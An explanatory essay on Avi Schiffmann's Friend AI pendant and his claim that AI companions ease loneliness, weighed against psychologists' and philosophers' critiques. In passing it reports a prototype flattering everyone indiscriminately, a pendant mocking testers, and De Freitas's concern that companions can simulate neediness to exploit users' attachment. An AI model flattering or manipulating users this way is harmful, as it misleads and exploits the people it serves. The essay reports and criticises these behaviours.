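# Avi Schiffmann's argument that AI companions can ease loneliness

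## Schiffmann, the Friend pendant and the meaning of loneliness

Avi Schiffmann, born in 2002, is an American technologist and the founder of Friend, a company that sells an AI pendant also called Friend. The pendant hangs on a cord around the neck, picks up sound throughout the wearer's day with a microphone, and sends the wearer remarks, some in reply to questions and some unprompted. Schiffmann sells it as a companion, and it does not book flights or draft emails. He argues publicly that companionship is a more valuable use of AI than productivity, that it can relieve loneliness, and that people's bonds with AI systems are a new kind of relationship.

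### From websites to a pendant

Schiffmann became known for nCoV2019.live, a website he built in early 2020 as a seventeen-year-old high-school student near Seattle. It automatically collected Covid-19 case counts and showed them in one place. Roytburg (2024) reports in *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace* that tens of millions of people used the site each day at the height of the pandemic. Anthony Fauci, then the US government's most prominent infectious-disease expert, presented Schiffmann with a Webby Award, a prize for work on the internet.

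He then went to Harvard for one semester and left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He and a fellow student, Marco Burstein, had made Ukraine Take Shelter, a site that connected refugees with people offering them a place to stay. Schiffmann claims it found housing for 100,000 Ukrainians. The site's critics included the Polish lawyer Kasia Chojecka, who worried that it did not verify identities even though many of the refugees were women and children. Schiffmann made similar sites for victims of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and for people looking for Black Lives Matter protests. Eventually he tired of nonprofit work, moved to San Francisco and turned to hardware. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he could raise millions for a "ridiculous, unproven, AI hardware startup" only because of those earlier projects.

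Schiffmann's first device, in 2023, was Tab, a round plastic pendant that he pitched as a productivity product. The jewellery trade magazine JCK reported that it was originally meant to transcribe meetings and took $100,000 in preorders. The Japan Times (2023) described how Schiffmann wore the pendant while recording a podcast and afterwards asked it how he had come across. The microphone had fed the conversation to an AI model as it happened, and the answer arrived as a text on his phone: he had changed the subject abruptly, and would have seemed more thoughtful if he had acknowledged what the interviewer said.

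Schiffmann had planned to start selling Tab in 2024, but he turned it into Friend after a lonely stay in a Tokyo hotel persuaded him that he wanted a companion more than a tool. He opened preorders at $99 on 30 July 2024, the United Nations' International Day of Friendship, and offered Tab customers the new pendant or a refund. The hardware idea had hardly changed. Friend was still a microphone on a cord, connected to an AI model whose answers appeared on a phone, but the model was supposed to talk about different things.

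Schiffmann had raised about $2.5 million by the launch. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, reported that he spent $1.8 million of it on the web address friend.com, though he told GeekWire that he had borrowed the $1.8 million. By October 2025 he had raised a total of roughly $7 million from investors including the venture firms Pace Capital and Caffeinated Capital.

### How the first pendant works

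The first pendant, which reached buyers in 2025 and cost $129, is a smooth white disc just under two inches across with a light in the middle. It has no camera or speaker. Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*, reported that it has a microphone, a Bluetooth chip and a link to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Schiffmann can swap the model, and at the 2024 launch he had named Meta's Llama 3.1 instead.

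In rough outline, the pendant's microphone picks up whatever is audible around the wearer. It has no wake word, such as the "Hey Siri" that activates an ordinary voice assistant, so it captures the sound of a meeting or a bus ride along with anything the wearer says to it on purpose. The pendant sends the sound over Bluetooth to an app on the wearer's iPhone, which sends it over the internet to Gemini, a large language model running on remote servers. A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Gemini's reply appears on the phone as a text message.

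This can start in two ways. The wearer can touch the light and speak, which marks the words as addressed to the pendant, or the system can occasionally send a notification of its own about what the microphone has picked up. The second way separates Friend from a chatbot in a browser, which does nothing until somebody types. Because the microphone was already on, the wearer does not have to tell the story from the beginning, an advantage Schiffmann calls "context".

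Context also requires memory, and a language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Separate software has to save notes about the user and supply them to the model with the new words. Friend stores such notes as "memories", which the app displays as a graph. Schiffmann told Roytburg that their decryption key is stored in the pendant itself, so smashing the pendant destroys the memories too.

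Roytburg (2025), in *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*, wore the pendant for two weeks and found that it mostly did not work well. Replies took 7 to 10 seconds, the connection dropped, and she often had to press her lips to the disc and repeat herself. The problems were clearest in its unprompted messages, because the system could not distinguish talk near the wearer from talk meant for it. While a friend was describing trouble at work, Roytburg's phone lit up with a question about how she dealt with "this manager and VP". After a week and a half, the pendant lost her name. Yet at a comedy show it remarked on the comedian's good crowdwork, and when she mentioned "that Irish guy" who had harassed her in a bar, it picked up the reference at once. *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*, in Tom's Guide, was more positive, reporting that the pendant's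 well-timed check-ins "did make me feel more noticed". These are two reviewers' impressions of an early product. Engineering can fix faults like the lag and dropped connections, but working out who is talking to whom in a noisy room is a harder problem.

### Friend 2.0, prices and sales

On 30 July 2026, two years to the day after the first preorders, Schiffmann announced Friend 2.0, a new pendant that talks through a built-in speaker. It costs $249, nearly twice the first pendant's $129, and a subscription of about $10 a month extends its memory past 30 days. Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* also reported "updated AI models" behind the replies. It otherwise resembles the first pendant, including its shape and iPhone app. The company rates the battery for up to 15 hours.

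The other change is that each Friend 2.0 receives a random voice and character during setup, and the owner can neither swap nor rename them afterwards, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026). By contrast, developers such as OpenAI have been giving customers more voices and personalities to choose from, as Wright (2026) pointed out in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*. The company behind Friend also pledges on its website that "no friend will receive an update intended to erase its identity".

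The pledge makes more sense given what happened to the first pendant. Schiffmann had modelled its personality on his own, and it called early testers' meetings boring and made fun of them. After complaints, he toned it down for everyone. He told Roytburg that he had "lobotomized" it, and said, "I realized that not everyone wants to be my friend." An owner who had grown fond of the rude version had no say. Under the 2026 pledge, a change like that should not happen again, but only a dispute over a particular update would show where ordinary maintenance ends and erasing an identity begins.

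Sales have been small for a product with so much publicity. By October 2025, Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped about 1,000 of them, at a time when it had about 11,000 advertisements in the New York subway. Revenue was roughly $348,000, or $116 a pendant, which is consistent with a mix of $99 preorders and later sales at $129.

Schiffmann also told Roytburg that the median user sends the pendant 238 messages a day, or about one every four waking minutes, which is more than one would send to someone one is dating. The figure is his own, and it describes at most about a thousand people, all of whom had chosen to pay for an AI friend, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary lonely person would take to one. Such heavy use helps explain the company's finances, because every reply costs money to generate and buyers of the first pendant paid only once. Schiffmann said in the same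 interview that each active user cost him "an unfathomable amount of money".

### What loneliness is, and what kind of bond this might be

Schiffmann opened the blog post that launched Friend with the line "Friend is an expression of how lonely I've felt", which Dezeen's *Friend AI necklace* quoted. "Felt" is the right word, because psychologists use "loneliness" to mean a feeling, the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants.

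Social isolation, by contrast, means having little contact with other people, whether or not one minds. A retired man who sees his daughter once a month and spends the other days contentedly in his workshop is isolated but not lonely. A student who eats with her four flatmates every night can still be lonely if she believes that none of them would notice if she left. Isolation and loneliness often occur together, since people with few contacts are more likely to want more of them.

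Researchers also measure isolation and loneliness differently. They can assess isolation from facts such as how many people someone lives with, how often they see friends, and whether they belong to a club or a church, but to measure loneliness they have to ask people how they feel. The best-known instrument, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, is a set of questions about how often someone has certain feelings. A widely used short form has only three questions, about how often the respondent lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Other questionnaires measure how lonely someone feels right now. The difference in timing matters for a device like Friend, because a conversation might make someone feel less lonely that evening without changing how often they report feeling lonely a month later.

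If loneliness is the gap between the connection a person wants and the connection they feel they have, a person may become less lonely either by gaining connection or by wanting less of it. If talking to a machine feels like connection to the wearer, a pendant could reduce loneliness without adding any human contact. The wearer would remain just as isolated, or might become more so if evenings with the pendant replaced evenings out. Evidence that a device makes people less lonely therefore doesn't show that it makes them less isolated.

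An AI companion is an AI system whose makers designed it for people to talk to for company or emotional support, while an assistant is built for tasks. The two differ in purpose rather than technology, as the short step from Tab to Friend shows, though plenty of people also confide in general-purpose chatbots that their makers sell for work. Schiffmann contrasted Friend with the AI Pin, a wearable from the company Humane that was meant to do some of a smartphone's jobs. He told GeekWire that Humane was right to make talking to an AI easier, but that the use for such a wearable is "a Friend, not an assistant". He also distances himself from the many companion apps that offer romance, but is rather vague about what he offers instead. PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* quotes him calling it "some kind of confidant, friend, God, not really sure what it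 is".

Parasocial attachment is a one-sided bond with a celebrity, fictional character or other figure who does not know the person attached. In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote of "para-social" relations between radio and television performers and audiences who came to feel they knew them. A viewer may follow a presenter who has never heard of him for twenty years, worry when she looks ill and grieve when she dies.

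An AI companion fits that description only in part. A television presenter says the same words to a million people, whatever a viewer does at home. Friend's replies depend on what its wearer said today and, memory permitting, last week. When Roytburg mentioned the Irishman in the bar, she got an answer about her own life. The system knows its user in a way no celebrity knows a fan, in the plain sense that it holds information about the user and uses it.

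The pendant may not know the user in any fuller sense. Wright described a promotional video in which a woman has a seizure, wakes up injured in a hospital bed, and says she was thinking of her pendant, which she calls Vector, and hoped it was okay. She is plainly concerned for Vector, but the only evidence that Vector cares about her is the text its model produces, and a model can produce caring sentences whether or not anything in it cares. Schiffmann told Roytburg in 2024 that language models could become "genuinely sentient" very soon. If he is wrong, the caring is still one-sided, even though the pendant replies. Research on fans and celebrities can then help explain how people grow attached to a figure who cannot care for them, but it is much less useful for understanding how getting a reply affects a lonely person.

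## Schiffmann's case for an AI friend

Schiffmann has made his case piecemeal, mostly in interviews. He argues that companionship is a better use of AI than productivity, and that an AI companion can relieve loneliness. He also argues that the bond between a person and an AI companion is a new kind of relationship, so people shouldn't judge it as a bad copy of an old one. Finally, he claims that people who now find the idea repellent will come to want it. One can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, someone might think that a pendant comforts lonely people but doubt that many will buy one.

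### Companionship over productivity

Schiffmann most often tells a story about travelling in Tokyo with a prototype of Tab, his productivity pendant. "I was in a high-rise skyscraper in Tokyo, alone", he recalls in Fast Company Middle East's *This always-listening AI necklace wants to be your new best friend*. He told the CNN reporter Duffy (2025), in her podcast episode *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace*, that he was "very miserable" there and wanted a travelling companion. Tab could already recall what people had said in a meeting, but this did not help him when he had nobody to talk to.

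He drew a general lesson from this, telling Business Insider in 2024 that a friend who texts to wish you luck before an interview is "more productive" than an alert about a meeting that is about to start. The text may change how a nervous candidate feels when she walks in, while a reminder helps her get there. In a better-known remark, he told Duffy that everyone around him in San Francisco was trying to make people "do things 5% better", and that nobody would change the world much by making it "slightly easier to order a pizza".

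The comparison with pizza is weak, though, because productivity tools also include software that helps a chemist find a drug or gets an accountant home in time for dinner with her friends. To show that companionship is worth more, Schiffmann would have to compare it with uses like those, and he doesn't. He came closer in a July 2026 interview with WIRED's Boone Ashworth, which Fast Feed reproduced, when he said he was more curious about Friend's effect on people in "random Appalachian towns" than about "slight productivity gains for finance people in New York". That is at least a claim about who benefits, namely that a lonely person in a small town may gain more from company than a banker gains from a faster spreadsheet.

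He also has a business reason. According to TBPN Digest's *Avi Schiffmann on Friend* (2025), a summary of an interview on a technology talk show, he expects Apple and other large companies to make AI assistants interchangeable, while no company yet dominates companionship. Friend had a team of three in October 2025, too few to beat Apple at productivity tools such as calendars. Schiffmann would therefore have had good reason to leave productivity to others even if he had never been lonely in Tokyo, though this commercial motive doesn't make his claim false.

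### "Ozempic for loneliness"

In The Spectator's *Can an AI friend solve the loneliness epidemic?*, Schiffmann says he wants to create an "Ozempic for loneliness" and calls AI companions a "very effective way" to counter isolation. Ozempic is a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight. The comparison has some merit, because telling lonely people to make friends is a bit like telling overweight people to eat less. Both are sound advice that many people have tried and failed to follow, so a remedy that didn't require great effort would be very useful.

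But Ozempic works largely by reducing appetite. An AI companion that treated loneliness the same way would make its users want human company less. Schiffmann, however, usually describes an AI companion as company in itself.

His account of why people are lonely has shifted. In 2024 he told Roytburg that society was inevitably becoming less religious, more isolated and lonelier, and that products like his would "step up to the plate" as therapist, priest, mom, dad or friend. He admitted to Waite (2024), in *Are AI 'friends' the answer to humanity's loneliness epidemic?*, that technology was partly to blame, along with the way cities are built. By late 2025 he was more interested in people who have the wrong friends. He told Duffy that young people end up with whoever sits next to them in science class, and that a creative teenager may know nobody who cares about what she makes. He had been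 luckier with his own roommates, and wanted to "put them into a product". The teenager is still lonely in the psychologists' sense, because her connections are poorer than she wants.

Schiffmann thinks an AI friend helps mostly by being available and not judging. He told Waite that he can talk to the device at eleven at night and know that it will respond. He told Roytburg that the most important part was being able to "yap" to "some entity that's going to understand you", even if the reply was only vaguely relevant. This is close to what psychologists call "feeling heard", the sense that one's words were received with attention, understanding and respect.

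His best example is a woman in her fifties or sixties with a rare blood cancer. She emailed him that she could not discuss it with anyone else, had been talking to her Friend about it for months, and had found it a great help. Talking to a Friend might help because a husband or daughter who hears about the cancer is frightened too, and the patient may end up comforting them. But owners who got nothing out of the pendant have less reason to email him.

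### Supplement or replacement

Schiffmann has said fairly consistently that AI friends should supplement human ones. "I don't think it's a complete substitution", he told Business Insider in 2024, adding that it would be a good thing if one of a person's five close friends were an AI. In October 2025 he told The Atlantic that the pendant was not meant to replace "any relationship in your life" (quoted by Tangermann in *Cocky AI CEO Does Photoshoot in Front of His Subway Ads*). That autumn he also argued that talking to an AI could improve human relationships, because a companion can boost someone's confidence or calm them down after an argument, as Duffy reports in *How this tiny device became a symbol for the backlash against AI*. She also reports that he conceded some people could be at risk of replacing their human friends, though he thinks the benefits "significantly outweigh" the harms.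 He did not take any of this back in the July 2026 interview with Ashworth.

So his answer has hardly changed, except that he now admits the risk. It was never quite clear on whether an AI friend would replace a human one. A person with five close friends, one of them an AI, has four human friends. An AI added to five human friends would replace nobody, but if people only have time for about five close friends, it would take someone's place. In the 2024 interview, he also expected AI to fulfil the roles of therapist, priest and parent. *Business Insider* noted that nearly 10 percent of Americans say they have no close friends. An AI friend would have no human friendships to supplement in their case, and they are the people an "Ozempic for loneliness" should help most.

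### Context, and a breakup

Many chatbots are available late at night, but Friend is supposed to add context. In an example quoted by Dezeen, Schiffmann said a wearer can walk out of a meeting, say "that was crazy", and be understood. He told Waite that wearing the device was more like watching a movie together than like chatting, and that people lacked these "shared experiences". He said "You wouldn't put headphones over your dog" to explain why the device listens constantly.

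Schiffmann's main example is a breakup. "Maybe your girlfriend breaks up with you, and you're wearing a device like this", he told Roytburg in 2024. He thought you would then pay any amount of money to ask the friend who had been there what you did wrong.

Suppose the man and his girlfriend quarrel at the kitchen table. If he turns to an ordinary chatbot afterwards, he has to type out the story while upset, and he will tell it his way. He may leave out that he kept interrupting her, or that she had made the same complaint twice that month. A friend on the phone would also hear only his side. The pendant's microphone picked up both sides, and its software may hold notes on the earlier quarrels. In principle, then, the man could get an answer based on what he and his girlfriend actually said, which a friend could offer only if they had been in the kitchen too.

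For this to work, the microphone has to catch both voices, and the software has to tell them apart and save the parts that will matter later. The Gadgeteer reports that Friend 2.0 keeps those notes for only 30 days unless the owner subscribes. Without a subscription, the notes on a spring quarrel would be gone when the man looked back on it in the summer. Finally, the language model has to tell him something he won't like.

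In 2025, someone broke up with Roytburg during a tense call while she was wearing the first pendant for her *Fortune* review. When she checked her phone, one message read "The vibe feels really intense right now. You okay, Eva?" and another mentioned "so many wild fragments". She tearfully asked for advice, got a reply asking her to explain what had happened, and stuffed the pendant into her bag.

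She had to brief the AI companion just when Schiffmann had promised she wouldn't need to. The trouble started with picking up sound. A phone call may have made it worse, because a microphone worn on the chest would miss the other person's voice unless the call was on speaker. When she told Schiffmann about the faults she had found, he usually answered, "We're working on it."

One failure with early hardware doesn't refute the idea, and the pendant did better at simpler things. Days after Duffy interviewed Schiffmann, her pendant sent a message asking how the report was going, though remembering that someone has a report to write is much easier than following a quarrel.

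Better microphones would not guarantee useful feedback either. During the 2024 interview, Schiffmann asked his own prototype, which he called Emily, how he was doing, and the reply praised the way he was handling tough questions. When he asked how Roytburg was doing, the reply praised her for asking them. Emily had the context, but its feedback was still useless. Tab had done better a year earlier, when it faulted Schiffmann for abruptly changing the subject on a podcast, so the technology can evidently produce criticism. Whether an owner gets any depends on the personality the company writes.

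### WIRED's review and the case for friction

The first pendant's original personality drew plenty of criticism. It made fun of early testers, including two WIRED journalists, whose review, "I Hate My Friend", appeared in September 2025.

In TBPN Digest's *Avi Schiffmann defends Friend after Wired publishes 'I Hate My Friend' takedown* (2025), Schiffmann said that the reviewers had started out hostile, and that anyone who enters a relationship expecting to dislike the other party probably will. He was encouraged that the complaints were almost all about the pendant's personality rather than its hardware, which he took to mean that people were dealing with something like a person. He had written the personality to push back because he wanted to make users more confident and readier to act, which flattery would not do.

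The point about flattery is good, because praise from something that praises everybody carries no information, as Emily's two verdicts show. The point about character is weaker, because people can find a machine's manner annoying and still think of it as a badly designed machine. Drivers swear at the voice in their satnav without mistaking it for a companion. The hardware also drew criticism a few weeks later, when Roytburg complained mostly that the device couldn't hear.

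By then Schiffmann had already given in and toned the personality down. Roytburg wrote that she would have preferred the rude version. Yet in November he was still defending friction to Duffy, saying that a real relationship "can't just be so positive" and needs "the possibility to even lead you astray entirely". This is hard to reconcile with the companion who is there at eleven at night and never judges. A good human friend knows when to argue and when to listen. With the first pendant, Schiffmann had to pick one manner for all its owners. Friend 2.0 comes in many characters, but setup assigns them at random, so an owner who needs a listener may get a character that argues.

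### A new kind of relationship

On the technology podcast ACCESS, Schiffmann called Friend a "living electronic". In The Star's *A debate about AI plays out on New York City's subway walls* (2025), he says that people already share a room with a cat, a dog, a child and an adult, so "Why not an AI?" He described Friend to The Atlantic as a mixture of therapist, best friend and journal, and repeated that the closest equivalent is "talking to a god", though he knew people had disliked the comparison. He had told Roytburg the year before that Friend, like God, is an "omnipresent entity" that listens without judgment, is superintelligent, and is always there.

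Schiffmann's comparison to a god is weak theology, and the device is only present while its battery lasts. But people confide in most of the figures he compares it to, such as a therapist, a priest, a journal or a god, without expecting them to confide in return. On this reading, he is making the modest claim that one-sided relationships have always been part of a good life and that software now makes another one possible. His argument is weakest in calling the product a friend, because a friend is the one figure on his list from whom people do expect some give and take.

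"I really do believe that these are digital beings", Schiffmann told Duffy, and he expects people to campaign for AI rights one day. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that treating AI models as conscious is dangerous and could distract from human safety. Schiffmann calls that view "outdated".

The company is more cautious in its 2026 pledge than its founder is. Wright quotes the pledge's opening, which professes respect for "the grand unknowingness of how our new digital friends feel & think" and leaves open whether machines are conscious. The pledge then rules out updates intended to erase a friend's identity or "fundamentally change who they have become".

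The word "intended" matters here because Friend doesn't make the language models behind its pendants. If a supplier retires a model, every companion built on it may start to sound different, even if Friend didn't intend the change. Schiffmann acknowledged this risk in the September 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest, and said he planned to move to open-source models, which a company can keep running for as long as it likes. Until he does, keeping his promise depends partly on other companies. The pledge also covers only updates, and a companion whose owner doesn't subscribe will still lose its older conversations.

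He has also taken conflicting positions on whether a digital friend should be able to die. The company offered no recovery plan for a lost or broken first pendant, and he defended this on principle, telling Duffy that a friend can be hit by a car, that a dog that lived to 5,000 would be less precious, and that a natural end is what "makes it real". Two months earlier, he had suggested a monthly fee, similar to life insurance, for backing up an owner's Friend. It is odd to charge people to remove the possibility of loss if that possibility is what gives the bond its value.

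### Whether people will want it

Schiffmann told Business Insider during the first wave of mockery in 2024 that "people underlyingly want this". He told Duffy that the "prejudice" would fade because companions are so convenient and useful, and he expects AI companionship to become "a main cultural thing" in about five years.

The best evidence for this comes from outside his company. Duffy cites a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which nearly 75% had used an AI companion at least once and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Friend's website, where people can chat without buying the pendant, had hundreds of thousands of users by November 2025, according to Schiffmann. He had sold about 5,000 pendants by then, and in July 2026 he gave the same figure for the whole first run, when he was aiming to sell 50,000 of Friend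 2.0. People seem to want AI companions, but far fewer have so far wanted the kind that listens all day, which is the only kind with the context he thinks so valuable.

He also cites the median of 238 messages a day that he gave Roytburg, and says that power users sent more than 1,000 a day for 30 days in a row, or about one a minute over a sixteen-hour day. The median probably describes a few hundred people, since Gizmodo reported that 434 people had activated a pendant, which took only a single message, by late September 2025, days before he quoted the median.

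Even a perfectly accurate count would measure how much people use the pendant, while Schiffmann's claim is that it eases loneliness. Somebody might send 238 messages because the conversation comforts her, because it doesn't and she keeps trying, or because it has become a habit. Some messages could also be repeats, since Roytburg often had to say things two or three times. Testing the claim would mean asking users how lonely they felt before they had the pendant and again some weeks later, and comparing them with similar people who never got one. Schiffmann's figures include no such data.

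It isn't clear that Schiffmann's users were especially lonely. In 2025 he assured Duffy that they had "wives and kids and families" and were not antisocial people in basements. If so, their heavy use is weak evidence of what a pendant does for someone with nobody. But Ashworth describes the user videos Schiffmann released later as often bleak portraits of people with depression or "sheer loneliness". Schiffmann described the creative problem to him as "How do you make lonely weirdos look cool?"

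### Art, irony and how literally to take him

Schiffmann often talks about Friend as if it were a film. In 2024 he called it an "art project first, real product second", and told Business Insider that all his projects, including the refugee site, were "really just big art projects" that he had taken up partly out of boredom. He compared the subway campaign to an art exhibit. But in November 2025 he told Duffy that it was "unfortunate" to see the campaign as performance art, because it was just very good marketing, done artistically. By July 2026 he had moved back towards his earlier view, telling Ashworth that "Reality is so over; everything is ironic now" and that Friend was "both real but also, like, ridiculous".

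I think Schiffmann's argument deserves consideration even if he was joking, because his tone doesn't affect whether a talking pendant makes people less lonely.

Schiffmann's sincerity matters more when people have to take his word. Nobody outside the company can check the message counts, and a buyer who grows attached to a Friend is relying on the pledge.

He seems to mean the claims themselves. He has held to the one about productivity since 2024, and he repeated the comparison with God after people told him they disliked it. He also kept calling AI systems "digital beings" when he could have sold the same pendant as a toy. He did try that once, telling Waite in 2024 that Friend "really is not supposed to be that serious", but two years later the company was promising never to erase a digital being.

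## What critics object to, and how Schiffmann replies

In late September 2025, Friend put up white posters across the New York subway. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup’s Million-Dollar Ad Campaign*, reported more than 11,000 advertisements in subway cars, 1,000 posters on platforms and 130 larger panels. Schiffmann said he had paid $1 million for them, out of the roughly $7 million he had raised. One poster defined a friend as "someone who listens, responds, and supports you", and others made promises such as "I'll never leave dirty dishes in the sink". Within days, riders had written messages on the posters, including "go make real friends", "this is surveillance", "stop profiting off of loneliness" and "AI wouldn't care if you lived or died".

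Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had left the white space on purpose and that the vandalism was part of the plan. "The audience completes the work", he said. But he told Gothamist, a New York news site, that "originally I hated it" because people were ripping the posters off the walls, and that he'd had to "cope" by deciding that each clean replacement "refreshes the canvas". He probably expected the scribbling but not the tearing. He also listened to some of his critics. He told Duffy that he took an overnight flight to a protest against Friend, sat in a circle with the protesters for about an hour, and signed their document promising never to sell Friend to big technology companies for surveillance.

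Still, describing the graffiti as part of the work doesn't answer the criticisms people wrote. Some of them apply to any AI friend, and others only to Schiffmann's. If a charity gave away a reliable AI companion that only ever heard its owner, nobody could accuse the charity of surveillance or of profiting from loneliness, but a critic could still tell the owner to make real friends.

### A friend who doesn't need you

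The psychologist Clay Routledge (2026) argues in *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness* that people may be lonely more because nobody needs them than because nobody listens to them. He bases this view partly on his research into nostalgia. The memories people return to most are about being cared for and being there for someone else, and seldom about achievement. Routledge concludes that it's a mistake to treat connection as something one only receives, and that this is why people can be lonely even in kind and supportive company. A chatbot can simulate support, but because "chatbots don't need us", it can't make anyone matter.

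He adds that a chatbot doesn't freely decide to be there for someone, as a volunteer does. A mother who got free school supplies from church volunteers told a reporter that what stayed with her was that strangers had chosen to give up their time.

Philosophers have a related objection to the word "friend". Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility, pleasure and virtue. He thought only friendships of virtue, in which each friend cares about the other's good, were true friendships. Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, accepts that a chatbot can be useful and pleasant, but argues that better programming can only make it better at pretending to care.

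Schiffmann told a sceptical reporter from The Verge (2024) that "you need to suspend your disbelief". A filmgoer who suspends her disbelief may cry over a character, but she doesn't go home believing that the character depends on her. Routledge is talking about people who believe that they matter to someone.

Schiffmann has also tried to give the chatbots some choice about their contact with users. In 2024 the company said on its website that it had given each buyer's friend "free will" over when to contact them, according to Register (2024). Schiffmann told David (2025), in *The only real moat that exists is consumer mindshare*, that the chatbots on his website could block users. A friend's decision to stay means more if he can leave, but the company chose to give its chatbots that ability and could reverse its decision.

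The philosophers Munn and Weijers (2023) offer a better reply in *Can we be friends with AI?* They argue that there is no good reason in principle to oppose friendships between humans and AI, though they allow for practical worries if such friendships become widespread. However, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* argues that it would be wrong to buy an AI that had the capacities people most value in a friend, such as forming its own intentions and attachments. Schiffmann calls his pendants "digital beings" and sells them for $249. He needs to justify selling them if they really are such beings, and if they are not, they cannot care about their users.

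Schiffmann can answer this with his more modest claim, that a pendant offers a useful one-sided relationship, like the one people have with a journal. This also somewhat weakens Routledge's argument, because lonely people lack different things. A widower who nursed his wife for years may miss being needed, and a pendant doesn't need him. The woman with blood cancer who wrote to Schiffmann may have had a family who needed her but nobody she could confide in. Routledge grants that AI can make people feel heard temporarily. His argument shows that a chatbot can't supply one important part of human connection, but some lonely people lack a different part. More direct evidence on whether AI companions work comes from the experiment he cites, in which students became less lonely after texting a fellow student but not after texting a chatbot.

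### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Paul Bloom worries about what happens if AI companions do ease loneliness. He made the argument in *The New Yorker* in July 2025, and Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, summarised it for Bloom's department at the University of Toronto. Bloom calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul". It hurts, but it gets people to text a friend or show up for brunch. It also pushes them to control their moods, handle conflict and take a real interest in the people they already have. If a machine always soothed their loneliness, they would have less reason to learn to do these things.

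The poster about dirty dishes illustrates Bloom's fear that we may not like what we become without the discomfort. Living with a flatmate who leaves his plates in the sink is annoying, but it is one way to learn how to complain without starting a fight. Schiffmann told Gothamist, as a point in favour of AI friends, that if everybody had one among their five closest friends, it would raise most people's emotional intelligence and "really smooth out the variance in people".

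Schiffmann replies that talking to an AI gives people an outlet and so helps them with their human relationships. This could be true. A man might rehearse an apology to his brother with the pendant and then make it. But Bloom argues that after a soothing evening with the pendant, the man may no longer want his brother's company. Much depends on how long the relief lasts. If the loneliness is back by morning, the man again has a reason to seek people out, and Bloom has less to worry about, but the pendant would also do less to ease loneliness than Schiffmann hopes.

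Bloom's concession that AI companions could benefit elderly people and people with cognitive impairments gives Schiffmann a stronger argument. Loneliness is useful to people who can respond to it by finding company. A woman of ninety who has outlived her friends, or a man whose dementia stops him following a conversation, may feel the pain without being able to act on it. The same reasoning applies, regardless of age or illness, to people who have tried for years to make friends and failed, who are the natural customers for an "Ozempic for loneliness". But subway advertising also reaches people it doesn't apply to, such as a fifteen-year-old in her first bad month at a new school, whose misery may push her to make friends.

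### Attachments that are too strong

People grow attached to pets, to cars and, parasocially, to celebrities. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions attract especially strong attachment. He uses attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. It recognises attachment by four signs:

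- The person tries to stay close to the other party (proximity maintenance).
- Absence or loss causes grief and longing (separation distress).
- The person turns to the other party for comfort when upset (a safe haven).
- The bond gives the person confidence to go out and do things (a secure base).

De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions, though he calls the evidence for the last one the most tentative.

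He calls the companions "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that are usually found apart. A celebrity doesn't answer a fan, a dog responds without judging but can't tell its owner that she was right, and a human friend can tell her that but isn't always available. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology in the survey, and only the death of a beloved pet more. ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below every human relationship. Replika's users had chosen an app built for company, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of people who use each product.

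Friend's pendant adds a microphone that its owner wears all day. Schiffmann told Duffy about a user who plans to wear the pendant for the rest of his life, and he told The Verge about users who had built shrines to their AI friends. He considers such devotion a success. De Freitas doesn't think attachment is bad in itself, and would keep the availability and warmth that make it comforting. He objects to features that destabilise the bond, like abrupt updates, or that exploit it.

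One way to exploit it is to make the companion seem needy. People have an urge to give care as well as to seek it, and De Freitas argues that software can trigger this urge by simulating distress. This complicates Routledge's argument, because chatbots can seem to need us even though they don't. The woman in Friend's video who woke up in hospital worrying about her pendant evidently felt some responsibility for it. Feeling needed might make her less lonely, but it would also make the pendant harder to give up. De Freitas predicts that people who direct their care to an AI will have less left for other people. He proposes ways to test this but has not yet done so.

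In *The BMJ* in December 2025, two doctors, Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour, worry most about the young. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, they fear that a generation is "learning to form emotional bonds with entities" that lack human-like empathy and care. They want doctors to ask some patients gently about chatbot use, especially around holidays, and to treat problematic use as a possible risk factor in mental illness. They report that one in three teenagers would choose an AI companion over a human for a serious conversation. De Freitas, describing what looks like the same survey, says that a third *had* done so. That is a weaker finding, since a girl may turn to an AI once, about something she can't tell her mother, without preferring it in general. In their opinion piece, Shelmerdine and Nour acknowledge that AI could make support easier to get. They ask for studies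 of how common the harms are, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about growing up with such a bond.

When David asked Schiffmann how he would limit bad advice, he answered, "You haven't ever had a friend give you bad advice?" Human friends do give bad advice, but each one advises only a handful of people. Schiffmann told Duffy that he had essentially written the personality that everyone was talking to, so a mistake in it would reach all his customers at once. He did say that he felt "a large responsibility" for it.

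### Who profits from the bond

In *AI Will Never Be Your Friend*, Madu (2025) accuses companion companies of preying on lonely people. He thinks a real solution would include lower rents, support for parents and places where young people can gather, none of which a technology company has much reason to provide. Arnet adds that a company selling relief from loneliness depends on loneliness for demand. That alone proves little, because dentists also depend on toothache for business. It matters more whether the company earns more when customers get better or when they can't leave.

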